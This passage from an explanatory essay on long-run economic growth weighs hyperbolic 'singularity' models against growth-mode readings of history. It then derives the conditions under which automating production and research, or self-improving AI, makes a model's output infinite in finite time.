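### Why 2047 is not a forecast

Roodman offers the model as an "outside view", an estimate based on the historical pattern alone, to weigh against knowledge of the present. He explicitly does not claim that it should outweigh other views. Current evidence points away from acceleration, since population growth is slowing and income per person at the frontier has grown steadily for two centuries. Because the model reaches infinity, it must also leave something out, such as the finite resources and changing choices discussed in the first section.

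The errors also form a pattern when the model predicts each observation from the one before. If the model were right, growth would be as likely to exceed the prediction as to fall short of it, whatever the previous error. Instead, growth exceeded the predictions by increasing margins in 1820, 1870 and 1913, then fell short by increasing margins from 1960 onwards. Roodman (2020) puts the two-tailed p-value for the nineteenth-century surge at about 0.1, meaning that if the model were right, a deviation at least that large in either direction would have about a one in ten chance.

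The model fails for income per person. When it is fitted to GWP per person or to French GDP per person, half of the simulated economies explode by 6600 BCE. An equation with one variable cannot keep incomes near subsistence for thousands of years and then let them rise. This doesn't refute a hyperbola for total output, but it means the curve leaves out the escape from subsistence, one of the largest changes in economic history.

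Roodman takes the infinities as a sign of instability. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse as growth destroys something the economy depends on. He doubts the assumption that steady growth is the economy's natural state.

### Which description fits better?

Hanson's growth modes fit his data much better than a simple hyperbola does. The sum of exponentials had an average error of 1.8 percent, against 10 percent for the best simple hyperbola. But the comparison is unfair in two ways. First, the sum has eight adjustable numbers (a starting size and a doubling time for each of four terms), while a simple hyperbola has three and Roodman's model has four. Second, Hanson measured distance from a fixed curve, so if a plague sets the economy back by a century, every later observation counts as an error, even if growth then continues exactly as the hyperbola predicts.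 Roodman's method predicts each observation from the previous one, so a single setback counts once.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, also argued the point about parameters in a 2020 exchange with Garfinkel. He had fitted curves to random growth processes with no built-in steps, and found that two exponentials spliced together often appeared to fit well. He expected Roodman's model to outperform a series of exponentials in a fair statistical test, but this was a prediction, and his argument rested largely on simplicity.

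### Garfinkel's critique of the early data

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020), the essay that prompted the exchange, makes the fullest case against the hyperbolic reading. Garfinkel examined the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He compared several sets of population estimates, including archaeological ones that he believed economists had not analysed before, and found very little support for the claim. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a one-off transition explains that rise at least as well as hyperbolic growth does.

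Some of the figures behind the curve rest on very little evidence. An influential 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer explains acceleration by larger populations producing more ideas. Garfinkel traced its estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. When Garfinkel regressed population growth on population size using data up to 1700, the exponent that corresponds to B came out between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, so the data before industrialisation do not establish any acceleration. They do not rule it out either, because the top of the range is close to Roodman's estimate.

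Christiano replied that regressing growth rates on size lets short-term noise obscure the signal, and that comparing periods far apart works better. Suppose population grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700. The same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by about 13,000, and nobody thinks it grew nearly that much. Growth must therefore have sped up at some point after farming began.

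The argument depends on the population estimate for 1 CE. Christiano acknowledged that if population only doubled between then and 1500, a constant growth rate would imply about hundredfold growth over the earlier period. The usual estimates put that growth at around fiftyfold, so a constant rate would be much easier to believe. He accepted that noise in the 1 CE figure could be large enough to make any inference about acceleration before 1500 impossible. He also accepted that losing this evidence should leave everyone less certain, but he did not think it favoured separate growth modes.

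The archaeological evidence doesn't settle the question either. Researchers can roughly estimate population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period, and these estimates often show isolated bursts of growth in different regions. Papers on these data tend to attribute the bursts to intensive agriculture. Christiano objected that the supposed turning point differs from series to series, and suspected that people had placed it wherever growth happened to rise. Garfinkel agreed that this was possible, and thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for deciding between separate growth modes and one accelerating curve.

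Separate continents could provide independent tests, because Eurasia and the Americas had little contact before 1500. Roodman considered this approach but abandoned it because Eurasia dominates the world total, so studying it alone changes little, and McEvedy and Jones estimate the population of the Americas at only seven dates up to and including 1500.

### Was the Industrial Revolution a step?

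The data since 1500 are better, but they can support either view. World growth rose over several centuries, which looks more like a curve than a step. Defenders of separate modes reply that industrialisation reached Britain, continental Europe, Japan and China at different times, so a sharp change in each country would appear as a slow change in the world total. This might explain why the transition in Hanson's CES model comes as late as 2020.

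Regional timing explains only part of the gradual rise in growth, because growth also rose gradually within Britain. British GDP grew by about 0.6 percent a year between 1476 and 1781, far faster than a farming mode that doubles every 900 years. It then grew by about 2 percent a year until the early twentieth century. Britain never suddenly switched to the nearly 12 percent a year of Hanson's fully industrial mode. Income per person at the frontier looks more like a step, because it was nearly flat before 1820 and has risen ever since.

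Garfinkel did not think a real transition between growth modes had to look like two exponential curves joined together, especially in world totals, where the spread of technology between countries blurs the transition. He also warned against reading much into the exact shape of growth between 1500 and 1800, because population figures for most of the world in those centuries are still guesses, and because potatoes and maize from the Americas gave the Old World a boost that may never be repeated.

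His main reason for taking steps seriously was qualitative. Foragers could not accumulate much capital. Farming societies relied on plants and animals for nearly all their energy, had few educated people, and did almost no organised research. Industrial societies differ in all these ways. Modern countries also show that growth can surge once an obstacle such as bad government disappears.

Christiano granted that hunting and farming are distinct enough to produce a real break. But he argued that farming and industrial societies differ in many ways, which makes a sudden change less likely unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel pointed to accounts in which one change causes the next. In the economic historian Robert Allen's version, trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and the machines made growth self-sustaining.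 But Garfinkel agreed that coal mattered little before the nineteenth century, so it can't explain why world growth rose from 1500 to 1800. Christiano's argument is more convincing on this point. The later surge may have been a step, but growth was already accelerating before it.

### The slowdown since about 1970

The slower growth since 1973 is easier to fit with a mode that has a constant growth rate than with a hyperbola, in which the growth rate must keep rising as output does. Christiano accepted that the slowdown was among the main evidence against continuous acceleration.

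Without the random shocks, a singularity 28 years after 2019 with B = 0.55 would require growth of about 6.5 percent a year at the start, but actual growth had averaged 3.7 percent since 2000. Restarting the curve from that average would put the singularity around 2069, and restarting it from the IMF's 3.1 percent forecast for 2026 would put it in the mid-2080s. Even those dates assume that growth begins to rise again immediately.

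As Christiano noted, Hanson's preferred model has the same problem, because it places the world in the middle of a transition, in which growth should also be rising. Its parameters imply average growth of about 5.4 percent a year between 2000 and 2019 and nearly 6 percent in 2026. Recorded growth was 3.7 percent, and extending De Long's allowance for new goods would raise that only to about 4.4 percent. The sum of exponentials, with its steady 15-year doubling time, comes much closer to the adjusted figure. Growth in recent decades therefore fits a plateau better than a curve that is still rising, but it is also evidence against Hanson's preferred model, which produces the doubling time of about two weeks.

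### What each reading implies about future growth

If history consists of steps, growth should stay roughly constant until a new mode arrives, and the record offers no reliable way to date that arrival. Evidence that another step will come is also thin. Two past transitions show that such changes can happen, but a third need not follow, and if the Industrial Revolution was a one-off event, the past gives little reason to expect one. Garfinkel thought the most likely alternative to a hyperbola was messier than Hanson's, with irregular growth in each era below a rough ceiling that later changes raised. Such a pattern would give no basis for calculating the next doubling time.

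If output follows a hyperbola, acceleration is normal, and the last sixty years are either a long run of bad luck or the end of the pattern. Christiano proposed giving acceleration a significant probability during each doubling of output, while raising the odds of stagnation because growth has been slowing for decades. This is a much weaker conclusion than an explosion in 2047, and he summarized the historical evidence on a coming take-off as "maybe, maybe not". Garfinkel concluded that there is less reason to expect an explosion than the hyperbolic reading suggests.

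Over a long enough span, a series of separate growth modes looks much like one accelerating curve. In Hanson's CES model, growth becomes roughly 150 to 250 times faster each time output rises by a factor of a few hundred, which resembles a hyperbola with B of about 0.9. Roodman notes that an endless series of such modes would also produce a singularity. With a speed-up of 150 times and nine doublings per mode, the next mode would last less than five months, the one after it less than a day, and infinitely many more would follow within minutes. Hanson called an infinite series of modes quite unreasonable to expect, but thought one more worth considering. Even a mode with a "slow" doubling time of two years would go through twenty doublings in forty years, and he expected physical limits to stop growth within a few decades.

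For this reason, Cold Takes argues that a future growth explosion should be taken seriously whether the record shows separate modes or one accelerating curve, although the case would be somewhat weaker with separate modes. This is a fair argument against ruling out faster growth, but it is little help in estimating how likely faster growth is this century, because the dates come from the parts of both models that have performed worst.

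The readings differ about what warning people would get. On a hyperbola, world growth climbs over several doublings, so someone watching GWP could notice the acceleration while it was under way. In Hanson's account, a new mode starts as a small sector growing much faster than the rest of the economy. He gives scientific journals as a possible past example. Their number doubled about every 15 years from around 1750, when world product took about a century to double. A sector that doubles every two years adds only 0.4 percentage points to growth when it makes up 1 percent of the economy. Seven or eight years later, it makes up 10 percent and adds about 4 points. Computer hardware has grown at least that fast for decades without changing the world's growth rate in this way. Hanson observes that fast-growing processes almost always slow down as the size of the surrounding economy limits them,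 so rapid growth in one sector is weak evidence that a new mode has begun.

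## Why did growth speed up, and why did it stop speeding up?

The best-known explanation of the long acceleration is a feedback loop. More people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. The loop ended when families began to have fewer children. Output kept rising but no longer led to a larger population. If machines could do the work of people, investment could add to the workforce as births once did, and growth might accelerate again. The loop fits the broad record, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests, and there are other explanations of the Industrial Revolution.

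### One idea, many users

The loop depends on ideas being what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for others. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, contrasts computers with the code for a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the code only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per person.

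Nonrivalry leads to increasing returns. Copying every factory and its staff already doubles output, so doubling the ideas as well must more than double it. In Jones's simplest model,

Y = A^σ·L

where A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of workers and σ is a positive number that measures how much ideas raise output. Doubling L doubles Y. Doubling both multiplies Y by 2^(1+σ), which is 4 if σ is 1.

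### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined nonrival ideas with Thomas Malthus's view that population grows until it has used up any gain in living standards. People work a fixed amount of land, which Kremer sets to one unit, so output is

Y = A·p^α

where p is population and α is less than one, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. Income per person is A·p^(α−1).

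Above some level of income, ȳ, the population grows, and below it the population shrinks. If it adjusts quickly, income stays at ȳ and technology determines how many people there are:

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

When α is two thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 percent more people at the same income per person. Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested this premise across countries in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* and found that better technology and land before 1500 led to denser populations but not to significantly higher incomes.

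Finally, Kremer assumes that each person is equally likely to invent something however many others there are. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population:

(dA/dt)/A = g·p

where g is research productivity per person. Since population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology,

(dp/dt)/p = g·p/(1−α)

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1. Twice as many people means twice the growth rate.

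Using world population estimates from one million BCE to 1990, Kremer found that each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher. A straight line accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. However, he relied on the same doubtful early figures as everyone else, and *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* could not establish any acceleration in its regressions on data from before 1700.

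Technology might also have sped up its own growth, independently of population. Kremer calculated that this explanation would fit the historical record only if each doubling of technology multiplied its growth rate by about eight. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth rate showed no such increase.

### Testing the model on isolated regions

We can't test the model by comparing modern countries, because ideas cross borders. Belgium, for example, is rich because it can use inventions from everywhere. So Kremer looked at places that could not share ideas. In his account, the melting of the ice sheets around 10,000 BCE flooded land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and, under the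 model, should have advanced faster.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Model's prediction (people per km²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | – |

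Technology in 1500 followed the same order as land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers, and the people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If population had no effect, the chance of the four regions still inhabited ranking in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 counting Flinders Island.

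Those odds hold only if land area affected technology solely through population size. But a larger landmass also has more plants and animals to domesticate, and five cases are too few to separate the two effects.

The numerical fit is poor too. Kremer chose the value of g/(1−α) that reproduces the Old World's density in 1500. That value is more than six times the one in his world regressions, and with it the model predicts less than a sixth of the estimated density of the Americas. It also implies that the Old World's population was growing by almost 1.4 percent a year in 1500 and would become infinite about 73 years later. Kremer's figures put world population growth in that century at about 0.25 percent a year. He suggests that the starting population may be too low and that sub-Saharan Africa perhaps belongs in a separate region. With both changes, the prediction for the Americas rises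 to about 0.2 people per square kilometre, which is much closer but still too low.

Archaeologists disagree about whether population size drives technology at all. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) argues that it does not. According to Leiden University's summary of their work, *population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), they also found that Tasmania contradicts the population models. Tasmanians stopped making bone tools, but they made more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes after their isolation, according to a review cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*.

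Studies of living and recent societies give mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts toolkits better than population density does. A review quoted in *Expanding the causal menu* found that more than two-thirds of all tests failed to support the population hypothesis. Its defenders reply that researchers often count the wrong people, because a small group in regular contact with its neighbours can draw on their ideas. This objection is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test.

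### How the loop broke

As technology improves faster, population growth eventually fails to keep pace, and income per person begins to rise. In the fuller version of Kremer's model, population growth first rises with income and then falls. Parents have fewer children as wages rise because they give up more income for the time they spend on them, and they invest more in educating each child. Demographers call the change from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition.

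World population growth peaked in 1963 at just over 2 percent a year and had fallen below 1 percent by 2020 (Ortiz-Ospina 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*). Kremer's regression line would put growth at 4.3 percent for the 2024 population of 8.2 billion. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of around nine billion in about 2056, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. They estimate that fertility in 2026 is at most 2.19 births per woman, against a replacement rate of about 2.20, though the gap is well within measurement error.

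Income explains only part of the decline in fertility, which has fallen to 1.01 births per woman in Colombia and 0.87 in Thailand, both much poorer than the countries where the decline began. Whatever the cause, extra output now leads to more consumption, machines, schooling and research, but not more people. A larger economy therefore no longer makes the workforce grow faster, and output need not follow a hyperbola.

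### Why growth needs ever more researchers

The demographic transition explains why growth stopped accelerating. To explain what happens next, economists use an idea production function, an equation for how research turns into technology. A common one is

dA/dt = R^λ·A^φ

where R is the number of researchers. If λ is below one, doubling the researchers less than doubles the flow of new ideas, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ shows how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. It is positive if past discoveries help researchers and negative if the easiest discoveries have gone. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

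(dA/dt)/A = R^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is below one, the denominator rises as knowledge accumulates, so a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower growth. The growth rate stays constant only if the numerator rises equally fast. When the number of researchers grows at rate n, the numerator grows at λn and the denominator at (1−φ) times the growth rate of A. Setting these equal gives

growth rate of A = λn/(1−φ)

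The central result of semi-endogenous growth theory is that lasting growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, and ultimately on population growth. Moving more people into research raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) presents a semi-endogenous model in which more intensive research can alter the economy's path for a long time but never its final growth rate.

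If the number of researchers stops growing, each doubling of technology takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. When φ is zero, each doubling takes twice as long, which is the additive pattern described earlier for US productivity.

Jones attributes only about 20 percent of US growth since 1950 to population growth, which is consistent with the formula. The rest came from better education, a better match between people and jobs, and a rising share of people in research. None of these changes can continue forever. Without them, growth in income per person of 2 percent a year would fall to 0.4 percent, and even that would fade if population stopped growing.

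The theory has trouble explaining why growth was so steady in the meantime. Roodman observes that standard models produce constant growth only by assuming that an input grows at a constant rate, and US population growth has fallen fourfold since the 1820s. On the semi-endogenous account, rising education and research effort happened, for more than a century, to offset the forces slowing growth, which is possible but not something the theory predicts.

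### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by the same factor. The paper also finds declines across the other industries, products and firms it studies.

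If λ is one, we can calculate 1−φ from the size of the decline. Chip density grew by about 35 percent a year while research effort grew by about 6 or 7 percent, and dividing the second rate by the first gives about 0.2. For the whole US economy, Jones puts 1−φ at about 3, so φ is about −2. At that value, 1 percent annual growth in the number of researchers sustains technology growth of only a third of a percent a year.

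In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute this interpretation. They followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had risen. Firms with faster patent growth also had faster productivity growth, and that relationship stayed fairly steady. But the growth that firms achieved after allowing for their patents fell. More patents could still mean less progress, however, if each one contains a smaller advance.

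The disagreement affects how much machine researchers could raise growth. If ideas are harder to find, enough machine researchers could make up for it, but if ideas are plentiful and something else holds firms back, more research may do little. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* suggests the obstacles are slower diffusion of ideas between firms, slower workforce growth, and incumbents that use political influence to protect themselves.

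### Other explanations of the Industrial Revolution

Population alone does not explain why industrialisation began in Britain rather than China, which had far more people. When Kremer left out data after 1960, he also found a break around 1800, and he thought research productivity might have risen then. There are rival explanations of what changed.

Unified growth theory keeps the population loop and adds education. Roodman considers the version by Oded Galor and David Weil perhaps the most comprehensive, because it produces the Malthusian era, the Industrial Revolution and the demographic transition in a single model. A growing population slowly speeds up technological progress until education becomes valuable enough for parents to choose fewer, better-educated children. Their skills then speed up progress further, even as population growth slows. In this theory, machine labour could restart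 acceleration, perhaps more easily than births could, because copying a trained AI system adds workers and skills at the same time. But the machines would have to help create new technology as well as operate existing technology.

Other economists attribute the acceleration mainly to institutions. Douglass North, and later Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, argued that people invest and invent when secure property rights let them keep the rewards. If so, machine labour would accelerate growth only where the rules let people build it, use it and profit from it. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this view should lower confidence that a larger labour force is enough to speed up growth. The two explanations can work together. In Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999), the population loop operates throughout, but the most important factor in the move to modern growth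 is a rise in the share of output that goes to inventors.

The coal-and-trade account gives the least support for a restart of acceleration. Robert Allen argues that British industry took off because high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines profitable. If he is right, the cause was a particular set of prices. Abundant machine labour would weaken the incentive to save labour but strengthen the incentive to economise on whatever became scarce instead. The account gives no reason for growth to speed up whenever the workforce expands, and cheap energy might matter more than the number of machines.

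### If machines count as labour

In the Malthusian economy, labour could accumulate because extra food supported more people. This stopped when extra output no longer led to extra births. Later models rest on the inference that if machines can do human work, their owners can again turn output into labour by building more machines.

Erdil and Besiroglu express this with the production function Y = A·K^b, where K includes the machines that replace workers. Suppose investors multiply the machines and the research effort by x. The larger K multiplies output by x^b. Better technology eventually multiplies it by a further x^(λ/(1−φ)), because that is how far A can rise before the next discoveries become as hard to make as before. Growth is hyperbolic if

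b + λ/(1−φ) > 1

They take λ/(1−φ) to be 0.32 for the US economy, so any b above 0.68 is enough for growth to accelerate. The argument about copying a factory implies that b is one. Falling research productivity therefore does not by itself prevent acceleration, because growth in the machine workforce can more than offset it.

Kremer's Malthusian economy has to meet the same condition, with α in place of b. If land's share of output was one third, which he considered a generous estimate, α was 0.67 and the sum was just short of one. If land's share was one tenth, the sum was well above one. So either land's share was below one third, or ideas were easier to find in the past than now.

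The inference holds only if machines replace people in virtually all work, including research, because any essential task left to humans would again tie output to the number of humans. There must also be enough materials, energy and land as the machines multiply. Finally, new ideas must reach the firms that could use them, and the patent evidence casts doubt on whether they do.

For growth to keep speeding up, owners must also keep reinvesting. Malthusian families had more children when they had more food, without anyone planning economic growth, but building machines requires owners to invest income they could consume. Owners could stop reinvesting when they become rich, just as families stopped using extra income to have more children once they became rich.

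Erdil and Besiroglu find the argument persuasive even if the population loop is the wrong account of history. They are right that the algebra requires only nonrival ideas and inputs that people can copy. But if that account is wrong, there is no example of such feedback lasting through many doublings, and the argument depends on exponents that economists estimated from less than a century of data on human researchers.

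## How can automation make a model's output infinite in finite time?

Automation makes a model's output infinite at a finite date when a larger economy raises its own growth rate strongly enough. Automating all production work replaces labour with machines, which investment can multiply. That alone gives exponential growth, possibly very fast, but output stays finite at every date. For output to become infinite, the machines must also become more productive as output grows. In most of the models below, automated research makes them more productive. In a model from June 2026, data generated as a by-product of production does.

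### Automating one task at a time

Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, studied innovations that save labour but require more capital, and found that only countries with high productivity adopt them. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, reduce the model to its core. Output combines n tasks:

Y = A·X1^α1·X2^α2·...·Xn^αn

The exponents measure the importance of each task and add up to one. A unit of labour does a unit of any task that nobody has automated yet. Once a task is automated, a unit of capital can do the same. If firms divide capital and labour among the tasks efficiently, the formula becomes, apart from a constant,

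Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

This is the Cobb–Douglas function again, but α is now the combined importance of the automated tasks. Automating a task moves its exponent from labour to capital, and investment can increase capital but not labour.

The change weakens diminishing returns. Doubling the capital stock raises output by 26 percent if α is one third, by 59 percent if α is two thirds and by 87 percent if α is 0.9. It also raises long-run growth. With a constant workforce, capital eventually grows at the same rate as output, so output growth equals g + α times itself, where g is the growth rate of A. Solving for output growth gives

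long-run growth = g/(1−α)

If A grows by 1 percent a year, output grows by 1.5 percent when α is one third, 3 percent when it is two thirds, and 10 percent when it is 0.9. At α = 1, the economy no longer settles at a steady rate, and the formula divides by zero.

The simple model doesn't fit the historical record. Automation has continued since the Industrial Revolution, so growth and capital's share of income should both have risen steadily, but in the United States both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggest that people invent new tasks for workers as fast as they automate old ones. Aghion and colleagues offer another explanation, in which tasks substitute poorly for one another and labour keeps most of the income even as it does fewer and fewer of them. The formula therefore shows how automation can raise growth, but it doesn't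 predict how much growth each newly automated task will add.

### When machines do all the work

If α reaches one, labour disappears from the production function:

Y = A·K

A is now the output that a unit of machinery produces in a year. If people save a share s of output and a share δ of the machines wears out each year, the capital stock grows by s·A·K − δ·K, so its growth rate is

growth = s·A − δ

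If A is constant, output grows at the same rate. The table assumes that people save 25 percent of output and that 5 percent of machines wear out each year.

| Annual output per unit of machinery (A) | Growth (percent a year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | Output never doubles |
| 1/3 | 3.3 | 21 years |
| 2/3 | 11.7 | 6 years |
| 1.4 | 30 | 2.3 years |

Doubling A from one third to two thirds more than triples growth because depreciation stays at 5 percent. If A is below 0.2, the economy shrinks because investment cannot replace machines as fast as they wear out. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, likewise says in a technical note that the feedback makes a large take-off possible, but that the size of the take-off depends on investment, depreciation and any inputs that people cannot reproduce.

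A value of one third means that a dollar of annual output requires three dollars of machinery. Rich economies have roughly this ratio today, but people do much of the work. Machines working alone might produce less per dollar at first, so growth under full automation might not start out as fast as today's.

However large A is, growth is only exponential if A stays constant. A doubling time of six years remains six years.

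If A rises steadily, growth accelerates without limit. This is the first of the four examples that Aghion and colleagues use to show how AI could cause a growth explosion. When A grows at rate g, output grows at

g + s·A − δ

and the capital stock after t years is

K(t) = K0·exp[(s·A0/g)·(e^(g·t) − 1) − δ·t]

This is doubly exponential growth, so output never becomes infinite. If A starts at one third and grows by 2 percent a year, output growth starts at 5.3 percent, reaches 13.7 percent after 35 years and passes 30 percent after about 69.

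Output stays finite at every date, so this is a Type I explosion rather than a Type II. Aghion and colleagues introduced the two terms partly because people who forecast a "singularity" often don't make clear which type they mean. Their reading is that the computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted Type II and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave 2045 as the date, predicted Type I.

People might save less as they grow richer, which would slow the accumulation of machines. Trammell and Korinek show that this cannot stop the acceleration in the standard model of saving, where a given rise in the interest rate always raises people's chosen rate of consumption growth by the same amount. Saving would fall fast enough to stop the acceleration only if people cared less and less about extra future consumption as they grew richer.

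### Full automation without a sudden breakthrough

Full automation could also happen without a sudden fall in the cost of machines. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which robots can do all human work but cost too much to be worth building. As technology advances, wages rise while the cost of a robot stays the same. Firms start building robots when

K/L > (1/θ)·α/(1−α)

where θ is the amount of human work that a unit of capital can do as a robot, so 1/θ is the cost of replacing one worker. If α is one third, this happens once equipment per worker is worth half as much as a robot. If a robot that replaces one worker costs a million dollars, firms begin at $500,000 of equipment per worker. From then on, extra capital can do labour's work, and growth accelerates as it does when Y = A·K and A rises.

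Zeira's *Machines as Engines of Growth* describes a related feedback in which high wages encourage firms to use machines and the machines raise wages further. The process starts only if the economy is productive enough. Both models imply that rapid growth could eventually come from ordinary progress, but they offer little basis for predicting when. They also assume that machines able to do every job are possible at some price.

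### When machines do all the research

In the second example, machines do all the research while people still do some or all of the production work. To find out when this makes output infinite, we need two equations:

Y = A^σ·K^α·L^(1−α)

dA/dt = K·A^φ

The symbols mean the following:

- **A** is the stock of ideas.
- **σ** measures how strongly ideas raise output. If the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent, output grows by σ percent. It is not the elasticity of substitution, for which many papers use the same letter.
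- **K** is capital, which here also does the research.
- **α** is the share of production tasks that machines do.
- **L** is labour, which stays constant.
- **φ** is the effect of existing ideas on new discoveries, as in the previous section.

Suppose that capital grows in proportion to output. Then K is proportional to A^σ·K^α. Collecting the terms in K gives

K ∝ A^(σ/(1−α))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Now divide the research equation by A and substitute for K:

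(dA/dt)/A = K/A^(1−φ) ∝ A^(σ/(1−α) − (1−φ))

This is the hyperbolic equation again. The exponent on A is positive, and A becomes infinite at a finite date, if

σ/(1−α) > 1−φ

The left side measures how much a larger stock of ideas expands the capital that does research, and the right side measures how much that larger stock slows research down. If the two sides are equal, growth is exponential. If the right side is larger and population is constant, the growth rate falls over time.

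Aghion and colleagues use the simplest case, in which people do all the production work, so Y = A·L, σ is one and α is zero. Output then becomes infinite in finite time if φ is above zero. However, Jones estimates that 1−φ is about 3 for the US economy, which makes φ about −2. With σ at one and α at one third, the left side of the inequality is 1.5, half of what an explosion requires. Machines would have to do more than two thirds of production tasks as well as all the research. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same inequality in a different form and get the same threshold of roughly two thirds.

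Automated research might have a different φ from human research. Aghion and colleagues note that human researchers must spend ever longer learning what others have discovered, a burden that machines might escape. But if research gets harder because the easiest discoveries have already been made, it gets harder for machines too.

### Infinite output with some tasks left to people

The third example shows that an explosion doesn't require full automation of either production or research. The production function stays the same, but the research equation becomes

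dA/dt = K^β·S^λ·A^φ

where β is the share of research tasks that machines do, S is a constant number of human researchers and λ is the exponent on their work. Output becomes infinite at a finite date if

γ = [σ/(1−α)]·[β/(1−φ)] > 1

In engineering terms, γ is a loop gain. The first bracket is the long-run percentage increase in capital from 1 percent more ideas, and the second is the long-run percentage increase in ideas from 1 percent more capital. If their product is above one, each round of feedback is larger than the last. Setting β to one gives the condition for fully automated research.

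The derivation above takes a shortcut by assuming that capital keeps pace with output. When growth accelerates, capital falls behind. The condition is still correct, but proving it takes more care, and the published proof of the third example contained a mistake that Philip Trammell found and corrected. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, gives a shorter proof, which the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced in December 2025. It replaces the two stocks with k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ). Without depreciation, the equations become

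dk/dt = c1·a^n, with n = σ/(1−φ)

da/dt = c2·k^m, with m = β/(1−α)

where c1 and c2 are constants. Each variable now drives only the other. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that k eventually grows in proportion to a^((n+1)/(m+1)), so

da/dt ∝ a^(m(n+1)/(m+1))

The exponent is above one exactly when γ, which equals m·n, is above one. Depreciation doesn't change this condition, because it removes a fixed share of capital while the feedback grows more than proportionally with capital.

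If α, β and φ are all one half, output becomes infinite whenever σ is above one half, even though people still do half the tasks in each sector. If σ is one and 1−φ is 3, as Jones estimates, machines would have to do more than three quarters of the tasks in both sectors. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* reaches the same general conclusion, that automating enough of production and research can make growth hyperbolic.

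A model that meets the condition can still take a very long time to reach infinite output. When α, β and φ are one half and σ is one, the loop gain is 2. Once the economy has settled into its accelerating path, the time left is 4 divided by the growth rate of A, ignoring depreciation. If A grows by 1 percent a year and output by 1.75 percent, output becomes infinite in 400 years. Output growth doesn't reach 30 percent a year until 23 years before that point.

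The result also depends on the Cobb–Douglas form, where the elasticity of substitution is one. With a lower elasticity, any essential task left to people eventually limits output. Jones and Tonetti find that such weak links make the acceleration very slow.

### When an AI improves itself

In the fourth example, intelligence explodes first and output may follow. Aghion and colleagues divide tasks into cognitive and physical ones, and assume that an AI system improves its own productivity at cognitive tasks:

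dC/dt = C^(1+ω)

If ω is positive, cognitive productivity C becomes infinite at a finite date. But ω is positive only if the feedback within AI research is strong enough.

Infinite intelligence need not mean infinite output. If production can do without physical tasks, output explodes too. If physical tasks are essential, as Aghion and colleagues think, output is limited by productivity at those tasks, P. A superintelligent system might raise it through research:

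dP/dt = C^ψ·F(K, L)

where ψ measures how much intelligence helps and F is the contribution of capital and labour. Aghion and colleagues state that P also explodes if ψ is positive, but this is too general. With capital and labour constant, integrating the equation shows that P becomes infinite only if ψ is at least as large as ω. If ψ is smaller, P rises at an infinite rate on the final date but reaches only a finite level. For example, if ω is one and ψ is one half, cognitive productivity becomes infinite while the total gain in physical productivity is finite.

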